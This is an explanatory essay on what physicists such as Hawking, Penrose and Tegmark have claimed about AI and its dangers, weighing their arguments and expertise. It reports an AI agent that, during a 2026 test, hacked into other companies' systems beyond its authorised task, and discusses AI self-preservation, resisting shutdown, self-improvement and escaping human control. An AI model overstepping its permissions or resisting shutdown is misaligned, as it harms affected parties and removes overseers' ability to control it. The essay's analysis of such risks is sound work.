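# What physicists have said in public about artificial intelligence and its dangers

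## What kinds of claims do physicists make about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Physicists have argued about it in public for decades. Most of those a general reader will know are public physicists, meaning physicists who reach a wide audience through books, broadcasts, interviews or campaigns. They include the cosmologists Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees and Max Tegmark, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, and the string theorist and broadcaster Michio Kaku.

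Physicists were early to the subject, at least in the press. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, reviewed about 200 British newspaper articles that mention AI together with "existential risk", and the first she found, from 2007, was about a television series that Kaku presented. In 2012 Rees helped to set up a Cambridge centre for the study of threats to the human species, including AI. In 2014 Hawking, Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned about intelligent machines in *The Independent*. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, now perhaps the best-known person warning about AI, does not appear in Nerlich's account until 2023.

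Physicists' claims differ a good deal in kind, though, and evidence for one is often useless for another. Sorting them takes a little vocabulary.

### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT runs on LLMs. People who say an LLM "just predicts the next word" leave out the further training.

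Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but more precise definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten abilities that psychologists test in people, including working memory, mathematics and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% is AGI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has used a stricter standard, which requires AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. A system could meet the first standard and miss the second, because *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out the specialised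 professional know-how that such projects depend on.

Some researchers would drop the term "artificial general intelligence". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, so "as general as a human" is a contradiction. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. The objection has some merit as a point about wording, but people can still ask when machines will do what humans do, as long as they specify which tasks they mean.

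CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition comes from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning nonprofit that Tegmark leads. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already written in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

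One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. Both the AI industry and its critics discuss this idea. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the head of AI at Meta has warned that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities.

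Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The word entered public debate recently. Nerlich had come across it only in connection with car tyres before she began drafting her survey in 2023.

### Five kinds of claim

Penrose has long maintained that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers summarizes the case as arguments from Gödel's theorem, a result about what systems of axioms cannot prove, to the conclusion that human thought is uncomputable. This is a claim of mathematical impossibility, so most of the relevant evidence comes from logic. Test scores hardly bear on it, because a valid argument of this sort would apply to every computer anyone could ever build, and a particular chatbot's mistakes can't support an invalid one. But Gödel's theorem is not about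 minds, so the argument needs a further premise about what mathematicians can know, and that premise is not a theorem.

A different kind of claim concerns what present systems are or what they lack. Kaku, for example, dismisses chatbots as imitators. Penrose says in Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man* that it is "simply wrong" to think neural networks will develop something like human understanding if people train them for long enough, though this is also a claim about future networks. Machine learning researchers hold the evidence on present systems, because they build and test them and can look inside them to some extent.

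Claims about present systems also go out of date, sometimes only in part. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 0 for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 7 for reasoning and still 0 for memory. If a physicist had said in 2023 that LLMs could neither think through a new problem nor retain anything new, only the claim about reasoning would have needed revising by 2025. The 2025 scores are also weak evidence about later models.

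Physicists also make claims about when AI will reach certain capabilities. In an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that, depending on whom one asks, machines would reach superintelligence in "two, five or 10 years". He called himself "very humble" about the timing. The relevant evidence for such claims is measured trends in what systems can do and the track records of people who have made similar forecasts. Knowing how a model works helps, but predicting when its successors will arrive is a separate skill, which AI researchers can lack as easily as physicists can. A forecast also needs to define the event it predicts, or it can never be shown to be wrong. "AGI by 2030", for example, is a different forecast under each of the two standards described above.

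The claims that reach the front pages are warnings that AI endangers humanity, usually accompanied by proposals for what to do about it. Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" is the most famous. Physicists don't all agree on this. Rees told *The Independent* in 2023 that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not bring about the death of humanity. Tegmark told CBS News in September 2026 that the probability of losing control over the next few decades was "way above 50%", assuming a completely unfettered race to build superintelligent robots. Because his estimate depends on that assumption, someone who expects governments to step in could accept it and still think catastrophe unlikely.

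Claims about the danger of AI and claims about the remedy need different evidence, and a person can accept the danger while thinking a ban on superintelligence unworkable. Machine learning and security researchers know how today's systems misbehave. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an experimental agent had hacked into other companies during what was supposed to be a controlled test, Tegmark called it a "canary in the coal mine", as Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reports. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of a system for a while. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no such system exists to observe and everyone has to rely on theory and analogy. Judging the remedy takes expertise in policy, including whether states could enforce a ban, what it would cost, and who would cheat.

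Finally, physicists make claims about what intelligence or consciousness is, and two of the best known contradict each other. Tegmark told The World that intelligence "is all about information processing" and that the brain is a biological computer. Penrose (2019) argued in an Oxford talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, that conscious understanding is "something essentially distinct from computation", although he agrees that it comes from physical processes. In his theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch-OR), consciousness arises from vast numbers of non-computable quantum events in the brain. Neuroscientists and philosophers have most of the evidence on such questions. Penrose's theory is a partial exception because it includes a conjecture about quantum mechanics and gravity, which physicists are the right people to assess and which he expects experiments to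 be able to test.

Speakers seldom separate these kinds of claims. In the interview with The World, Tegmark makes four kinds within a few minutes. He says that intelligence is information processing, so machines much smarter than people are possible. He says that today's systems beat people at some tasks and fall well short at others, and that the gap may close within years. He also says that intelligence gives power, as it gave humans power over the tigers they keep in zoos, so a smarter species would end up in charge. These claims sound like a single argument, and a listener who agrees about the tigers may not notice having also accepted a theory of mind and a forecast. A neuroscientist could dispute the theory, or a forecaster the dates, without disputing the other claims.

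### Degrees of outsider

Some physicists who speak publicly about AI have done no AI research, and Hawking is the usual example. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied the prestigious commentators who presented AI as a threat to human existence between 2014 and 2018, and judged their knowledge of AI "questionable", though their expertise in other fields was undeniable. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos names Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as people who influenced policy debate despite having little or no knowledge of AI programming. That seems a fair description of Hawking, but whether it counts against him depends on what he was claiming. Programming knowledge matters a great deal to a claim about what current software can do, but rather less to a claim about what would happen if machines came to outthink people.

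Tegmark is more of an insider in AI. He made his name in cosmology and took up AI research later, while remaining a professor at MIT, where he now works on both AI and physics. He also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most senior figures in AI. This shows that people in the field accept him as a colleague, but not necessarily that they think highly of his research. The committee list gives his affiliation as the Future of Life Institute, so he may have the seat because of his campaigning.

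Retrained physicists are at the far end. They trained in physics and now do AI research as their main work. Jared Kaplan, who was a theoretical physicist before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, is one. Such people are not outsiders in machine learning, though they can still be outsiders on consciousness or arms control.

### Standing and argument

Epistemic trespassing means judging a question in a field where one lacks the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it. The trespasser is usually an expert in another field, so people listen.

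The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the idea its fullest treatment in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). The paper begins with Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed publicly that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effect. Ballantyne holds that expertise requires both enough evidence and enough skill to weigh it, and that it is always relative to a field at a particular time. Asking whether a physicist is an outsider on AI is therefore too coarse. Penrose, for example, makes claims in both logic and neuroscience, but because he is a mathematician as well as a physicist, his expertise is much closer to logic.

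Many questions also belong to several fields, and Ballantyne calls these hybridized. His example is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all help answer. The danger from AI is surely another such question, so a machine learning researcher who recommends an international treaty is trespassing too, at least a little. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, raises a related worry about who gets to decide where the boundaries of expertise lie.

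Ballantyne thinks people who find that they have trespassed usually have two good responses. They can acquire the missing expertise, as the philosopher Al Mele did when he learned the science after neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. Or they can stop holding confident answers, which still leaves them free to investigate. They may also make conditional claims about what follows if the other field establishes something. A physicist could properly say that if machines become far more capable than people, controlling them will be hard, and leave others to judge whether machines will become that capable. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient than Ballantyne in thinking that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they add that the outsider must know whom to defer to and must take the existing debate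 very seriously.

All of this concerns whether the speaker is in a position to judge. Whether the argument is good is a separate question, though people constantly confuse the two. Ballantyne holds that learning one has trespassed is a reason to lower one's confidence, because it reveals something about how one reached the belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. An argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether its author has won a Nobel prize or trained a neural network. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* reports a conventional wisdom that separates the two questions, holding that Penrose's theory is almost certainly wrong but that Penrose is brilliant.

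A physicist's standing matters more when less of the reasoning is public. Penrose published his argument from Gödel's theorem step by step, so logicians can check it without considering who he is. CBS News reported Tegmark's figure of "way above 50%" without a derivation, so readers who want to use it have to judge it mostly by what he knows about AI and how his earlier judgments have turned out.

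## Was Stephen Hawking's warning about AI well argued?

Hawking gave reasons for his warning, but he spread them over four years of articles, interviews and speeches, and his best-known sentence on the subject contains none of them. Together, the reasons make a respectable case that very capable AI could be disastrous and that people should work out how to control it beforehand. They don't support the more confident claims he sometimes made, such as that an AI able to match humans "would take off on its own".

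### What he said, and when

Hawking's earliest full statement is *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article he wrote with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek for The Independent in May 2014, when a Hollywood film about superhuman AI was in cinemas. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that the laws of physics allow machines to outdo brains, described how such machines might improve themselves, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

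Hawking made his remark about "the end of the human race" that December. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new speech software, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. He said that primitive AI had proved very useful, but that he feared the consequences of creating something that could match or surpass humans. He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", couldn't compete. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't explain what such a machine would be trying to do, or why that would hurt anyone.

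He filled that gap in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. Tegmark (2015) reproduced the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. He compared a superintelligent AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but drowns them because their anthill is in the area to be flooded. He added that AI researchers had no consensus about when human-level AI would arrive, and told readers not to trust anyone who was sure it would or wouldn't come in their lifetime.

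Hawking's later speeches added little to the argument. When he opened a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he said that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours, according to the University of Cambridge's transcript, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. This fits poorly with his anthill analogy, which shows that harm can occur without anyone willing it. In November 2017 he told a technology conference in Lisbon by video that he was an optimist. Detrick (2017) notes in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* that only a week earlier he had told *Wired* that AI would eventually replace humans altogether.

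The Lisbon speech also contains an odd borrowing from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'* quotes Hawking as saying that we can't know whether AI will help us infinitely, sideline us or destroy us. Carpenter had used nearly the same words in 2014, when the BBC quoted him as someone less gloomy about AI than Hawking.

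The fullest version of Hawking's warning is the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, after his death. Much of it is pieced together from the earlier statements, but it isn't fully consistent with them. The chapter promises "great prosperity and equality", although the 2014 article said that AI might bring "great wealth and great dislocation" and Hawking had said on Reddit that technology seemed to be driving inequality up.

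### The premises

Stripped of repetition, the argument runs as follows:

1. The laws of physics allow machines that compute better than human brains.
2. A machine better than people at designing AI could redesign itself repeatedly and end up far ahead of them.
3. Biological evolution is too slow for humans to keep up.
4. The machine's goals might not be ours, and it would be very good at achieving them.

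So a machine like this could end human control of the future, and perhaps humanity itself. The argument also depends on someone building the machine. To support this, the 2014 article cites an "arms race" in information technology and large investments in it.

Hardly any of this rests on cosmology or the other work that made Hawking famous. The first premise is about physics, but it is only the claim that no known law forbids something, which any physicist could have made. The 2014 article credits the second to I. J. Good, who described repeated self-improvement in 1965. The novelist Vernor Vinge later called the result a singularity. The third is school-textbook biology. Hawking credited part of the fourth to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and the general worry about machines with the wrong objectives is older still. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*,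 which Russell wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in 2016, traces that worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined it at book length in *Superintelligence*, published the same year as Hawking's article.

Hawking was therefore passing on an argument that people in and around computer science had made for half a century. A reply to him in The Conversation quotes Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not coming soon, but that the dangers were serious and people should think about them early. This answers much of the complaint that Hawking was an outsider. The argument's premises could still be false, and plenty of AI researchers at the time thought some of them were.

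### Can a machine outdo a brain?

Hawking defended the first premise in two ways. In 2014 he argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to perform more advanced computations than those in a brain do. This is hard to dispute, but it supports the premise only if intelligence is computation, or if computation can at least do the same jobs.

The chapter tries to fill that gap with an argument about earthworms. Hawking saw no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he thought evolution implied that there can be no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human's. It would follow that computers can in principle match or exceed human intelligence.

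Both steps are weaker than they look. Evolution's small changes can add up to a difference in kind, and Hawking says on the same page that at some point information processing became so intelligent that living things became conscious. As for the worm, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had asked for evidence in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published a few weeks before the BBC interview. Brooks says that treating brains and computation as the same thing is an intellectual shortcut. He wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain that produced all the worm's behaviours before he would believe that anyone might simulate a human cortex within 50 years.

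Brooks was right that nobody had shown this. But the warning doesn't depend on it, because a machine could outdo people at planning, engineering and persuasion without working the way a brain does, much as aircraft fly faster than birds without flapping. Hawking's argument would have been better if he had left out the worm and kept to the 2014 version. Penrose, who had worked with him on black holes, rejects even the weaker claim that computation could do everything human understanding does. If Penrose is right, computers will never be able to do some things that people can, but that alone doesn't show that they would be harmless.

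Another of Brooks's objections applies to all talk of machines "overtaking" people. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) borrows Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "intelligence", into which people pack many different meanings. Hawking did talk as if there were a single scale, saying that machines might one day exceed us by more than we exceed snails, but real systems are ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. This objection does not defeat Hawking's argument if one replaces "more intelligent" with "better at AI design", which is how he put the threshold on Reddit.

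### Would it improve itself?

Most of the warning's drama comes from its second premise. In his chapter, Hawking reaches the threshold by extrapolating Moore's Law, which he states as a doubling of computers' speed and memory every eighteen months. He thought that if this continued, computers would probably overtake humans in intelligence within a hundred years. A century of such doublings would multiply computing power by about 10<sup>20</sup>.

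Brooks replied that more computing doesn't by itself produce more intelligence. People had built winged aircraft for over a hundred years, he pointed out, before researchers got one to land on a branch as a bird does. The researchers succeeded by working out the mathematics of stalling, with help from faster computers. This is a fair objection to Hawking's account of how machines would reach the threshold, but a weaker one to Good's idea, in which the machine does the mathematics as well.

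Whether self-improvement becomes an explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before, which neither Good's idea nor Hawking's version of it specifies. Suppose a system's ability at AI design is *I*, and that *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *k* is greater than 1, *I* becomes infinite in a finite time, which is roughly what people mean by an explosion. If *k* is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If *k* is one half, ability grows as the square of the time elapsed, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The rate of improvement keeps rising in all three cases, so Hawking's phrase "at an ever increasing rate" could be true of a process that people had decades to get used to. Solomonoff expected something much faster, with perhaps a month between having no serious machine intelligence and having a very intelligent machine.

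When Hawking warned in 2014 of an AI that could improve itself "without human help", nobody could measure progress toward one. Now people can measure a little. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That large change in six months makes Hawking's premise look much less like science fiction than it did in 2014. But people still supervised the work, so it falls short of what he described. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

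The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI may also help with the work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking the results. Evidence for Hawking's version would have to show that research is speeding up and that each gain makes the next one come sooner. AI's share of the work would grow early in an explosion, but it would also grow if AI became a very useful research tool and progress then settled at a steady, faster rate.

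### Could people keep up?

AI researchers mostly didn't challenge the third premise, perhaps because human brains clearly won't evolve noticeably in a century. But people have always dealt with new technology through institutions and other technology rather than evolution. They might use safer AI systems to monitor a dangerous one.

If the predictions in Hawking's own book are right, humans aren't limited by evolution, and his premise looks even weaker. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reports that he expected some people to edit their genes to become "superhumans" and keep improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate, since there is "no time to wait for Darwinian evolution". The book's chapter on AI also looks forward to connecting brains to the internet. He could have answered that edited children still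 take twenty years to grow up, while software might take weeks to revise. That is a better premise than the one he gave the BBC, but it depends on the fast form of the second premise being true.

### Would its goals differ from ours?

AI researchers objected most strongly to the idea that a machine would develop its own purposes. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (UW CSE, 2014), a post from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes Oren Etzioni, a professor there who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni thought the fear confused intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that saying an AI will start pursuing its own purposes is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations. Brooks agreed that learning to recognise cats gives a machine no "intent". Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University,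 told the news agency AFP that evolution had wired the motivation to survive into humans, and that building it into machines would be very difficult (Ingham and Mollard, *Artificial intelligence*, 2014).

Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, and this weakens Hawking's talk of "a will of its own", but it weakens his anthill analogy much less. Hawking told a biologist on Reddit that it would be a mistake to assume AIs will have the sort of goals that evolved creatures have. He then gave Omohundro's argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve if one still exists and has more resources. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent system would probably come to seek both as a means to its other goals, even if nobody built in Tucker's survival motive.

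Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can represent their own shutdown and plan around it, and whose objectives are open-ended enough to make doing so worthwhile. A chess program can't win after being switched off, but it doesn't resist because its model of the world contains only chess. Developers have some choice about whether to build systems that meet these conditions.

A machine also doesn't need to understand people to harm them. Nerlich quotes the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who pointed out in 2015 that Ebola and HIV wreak havoc without any reflection. Brooks unintentionally gave another example, the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company. He described it as perhaps the most self-directed robot then in use, and said that it can't tell a person from any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist. He meant this to be reassuring, and it is for a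 vacuum cleaner, but Hawking was worried about a much more powerful machine that took no notice of people.

Brooks still has a point, though, because people who see a machine doing damage will try to stop it, which ants can't do to a dam. To get past them, the machine would need to act very fast, spread widely, or understand people well enough to outwit them, and Brooks thought this last ability was extremely far off. In his chapter, Hawking asks whether humans could just pull the plug, and answers with a joke about a computer that declares itself God and fuses the plug. Omohundro's argument, which Hawking had used three years earlier, would have been a serious answer.

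Etzioni's comparison of AI to a calculator has become less convincing. Companies now sell AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps, because customers want autonomy as well as intelligence. During 2026 developers, including OpenAI in July, disclosed several cases in which agents had acted beyond what people had authorised. These cases confirm that a system can do harm while pursuing a task even when neither the system nor any person is malicious. People found out and stepped in, so the cases don't confirm that such systems can't be stopped, nor do they show that the systems redesign themselves.

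### Was it too early to worry?

Many replies accepted the argument, or at least didn't attack it, but objected that the danger was far off. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, told AFP that full AI wouldn't come in his lifetime. Brooks thought centuries most likely. Andrew Ng, who then led research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London was one of the milder critics. Ingram, in a news item for the college, counts him among many academics with a "less pessimistic outlook".

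As evidence that human-level AI was a long way off, Etzioni wrote in 2014 that programs couldn't pass science tests for nine- and ten-year-olds, which chatbots now do easily. Brooks cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found experts no more accurate than anyone else, and concluded that everybody was guessing. That would make the estimate of "centuries" a guess too, and the analysis much better supports Hawking's advice to distrust anyone who was certain either way.

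Timing also matters less to the argument than the critics supposed. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reports Etzioni's view in 2016 that AI had a long way to go before anyone should worry about handing the world over to machines. But he also told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more. Hawking's chapter says that computers will probably overtake us within the next hundred years. Their dates were compatible, though they disagreed about how forcefully to warn of the danger and whether the research should start now.

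That same year Etzioni surveyed AI researchers, and 67.5% said that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He took this to show that few experts thought it a threat. As Russell and Dafoe replied, he hadn't asked about threats, and Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". They added that nobody would ignore climate change because the worst of it was over 25 years off. They preferred a survey by Bostrom of the most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or catastrophic. This shows that the worry wasn't confined to outsiders, and *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, lists prominent researchers who shared it. Bostrom's survey gives weaker support to Hawking's own claim, since "on balance bad" includes many outcomes in which humanity survives.

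Ng's comparison is the best of the timing objections because it concerns whether people would have warning, as well as when the danger might arrive. If Mars ever became crowded, people would see it coming and could deal with it then. Whether AI is like that again depends on the second premise. Waiting has some merit if machines improve gradually, with plenty of visible failures on the way, but none if Solomonoff was right about the month.

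Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, made a different complaint, telling AFP that Hawking had "no evidence" that AI would develop separately from humans. This is a fair criticism of the BBC interview, where Hawking said what AI *would* do. On Reddit he said only that we "may" face an intelligence explosion, and he asked for research into making AI beneficial, begun decades ahead if necessary. The possibility alone is enough to justify that research, given the stakes and how little it cost in 2015. Justifying a halt to AI development would require some estimate of how likely the disaster is, and Hawking never gave one.

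## What has Max Tegmark argued, and does he speak as an outsider?

Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, puts the probability that superintelligence would escape human control at about 90%, and he wants governments to prohibit it. Hawking never gave such an estimate. Tegmark has run a machine learning research group at MIT for years, so he is not an outsider to the field. But his case for prohibition rests mostly on claims about rivalry between companies and states, and about machines nobody has built. His research gives him only a small advantage over other well-informed people on those subjects.

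### From cosmology to open letters

Tegmark made his reputation by getting precise measurements of the universe from maps of galaxies and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. His interest in AI was partly emotional. He told Anthony in an interview for *The Observer* that he had once wept outside the Science Museum in London, because an exhibition there had made him think that whenever people understand how some aspect of themselves works, they make it obsolete.

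In 2014 Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The institute brought AI researchers and other academics to a private meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and published an open letter that asked for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but not for a slowdown. The signatories included Hawking and Musk, but also Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. Musk then gave the institute $10 million, much of which it granted to researchers. A second letter that summer asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to a newspaper report that Nerlich quotes, Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed it. States have never agreed on a ban.

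In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the institute went much further in a new letter, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports more than 33,000 signatures. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed, while LeCun publicly refused. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he hadn't expected the letter to stop the work, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

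If Tegmark never expected a pause, it is fairer to judge his letter as an attempt to make worry about AI respectable. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed another organisation's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though they might have done so without Tegmark's letter.

The institute's statement of October 2025 drops the time limit and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, all signed. The list is evidence that the worry crosses party lines, but most of the famous signatories are not authorities on the technical question. No government has adopted the prohibition, though Common Dreams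 reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, has called for one.

Tegmark doesn't oppose superintelligence on principle. He told *The Guardian*, in remarks reproduced by MIT News, that it might be "the greatest empowerment moment in human history" if people could build and control it.

### The argument for prohibition

Tegmark makes his argument most fully in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and argues that it doesn't depend on what it runs on. A program gives the same results on any computer that can run it, whatever the chips are made of. So if brains are computers made of cells, intelligence doesn't require cells. Penrose denies that brains are computers. But Tegmark's premise is easier to defend than Hawking's comparison with earthworms, because by his definition, anything that accomplishes complex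 goals is intelligent, whether or not it works like a brain.

He then argues that a capable machine with the wrong goal is dangerous even if it has no feelings. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has a goal in the sense that it pursues a target. In July 2026 he told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals of their own, citing the OpenAI agent that had just broken into other companies' computers. By his account, it spent four and a half days on a task before working out that the best approach was to hack its way onto the open internet. The incident is a good example of how a machine can be dangerous in pursuit of a goal, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems have goals of their own, since people had set the task and the agent chose a method they hadn't authorised.

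Because AI companies compete, Tegmark's argument for caution becomes an argument for law. Newsbomb's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου*, a Greek report of an interview he gave to *Corriere della Sera*, reports him saying that Musk, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all see the danger but don't trust one another. Suppose an executive thinks disaster is 30% likely if his own company builds superintelligence first and 60% likely if a rival does. He will race, even though he would much prefer that nobody built it, and he can safely stop only if an outside rule binds his rivals too.

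In the same interview Tegmark said that the loss of control over AI had already happened. He seems to have meant that nobody can stop the race. His 90% figure is for something quite different, machines escaping human control.

The argument from competition applies to states as well, which is a problem because no authority above them can make the rule. Trump, asked about controls on AI that July, said he didn't want to come second to China because "whoever wins with AI is going to win". Tegmark replied that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose and take everyone else down too. He introduced this as "just speaking from my expertise as a scientist, an AI researcher". But no experiment in machine learning bears on this claim, and anybody could give his reason, which was again the comparison with zoo animals.

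If governments believe Tegmark, each has a selfish reason to stop, and a treaty would be fairly easy to keep. If they don't, a treaty would need inspections that nobody has yet tried, and a country that stopped alone might fall behind. Tegmark debated this with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Superintelligence*. The show notes list legal liability, other forms of regulation and the risks of a unilateral ban among the topics.

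### LeCun and the critics of extinction talk

LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Tegmark and Bengio in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential threat. LeCun has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and has little to do with intelligence. He expects engineers to design machines that serve people and to make them safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

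Tegmark can answer the first point with Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, which doesn't assume that AI has an urge to dominate. The comparison with jet engines is harder to answer. Engineers made jets safe by studying crashes, and the same method works for AI as long as people survive the early failures and can correct them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, warns that there may be only one chance to control the first superhuman systems. Nobody has shown that this is so, and it is probably the question Tegmark and LeCun most need to settle.

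Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms happening now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, answered the 2023 letter within days. They objected that it focused on imaginary "digital minds" when companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable. It also criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, so that a small change in the odds of extinction outweighs building a hospital.

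Neither complaint fits Tegmark very well. He told Democracy Now! that it is a mistake to ask what *will* happen with AI, because the question turns people into bystanders. And someone who thinks superintelligence may be ten years away doesn't need any special concern for the far future to worry about it, since most of the people at risk are already alive. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he compares the threat to an asteroid on its way to Earth. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* counters that companies are not very close to a system that could threaten humanity and that most effort should go to more urgent risks, but it accepts that the larger danger must eventually be faced.

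Tegmark's best reply on displacement is that one remedy would serve both causes. His complaint that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches" is about inspection before sale. The newsletter *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) reports that he also compares AI with prescription drugs, which need years of trials, and blames the lack of similar checks for teenagers' suicides after using chatbots. Testing before release could plausibly help with chatbots that harm teenagers and with systems that might escape, but it would do nothing for the exploited workers in Gebru and Bender's reply.

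### What his research group has done

Much of Tegmark's AI research is about what goes on inside neural networks. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), he and his student Wes Gurnee gave the names of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of language models made by Meta, and recorded the models' internal activity. They looked for weighted sums of that activity that would predict each place's latitude and longitude, and these worked well on places they had held back for testing. A similar method recovered dates for historical figures and news headlines.

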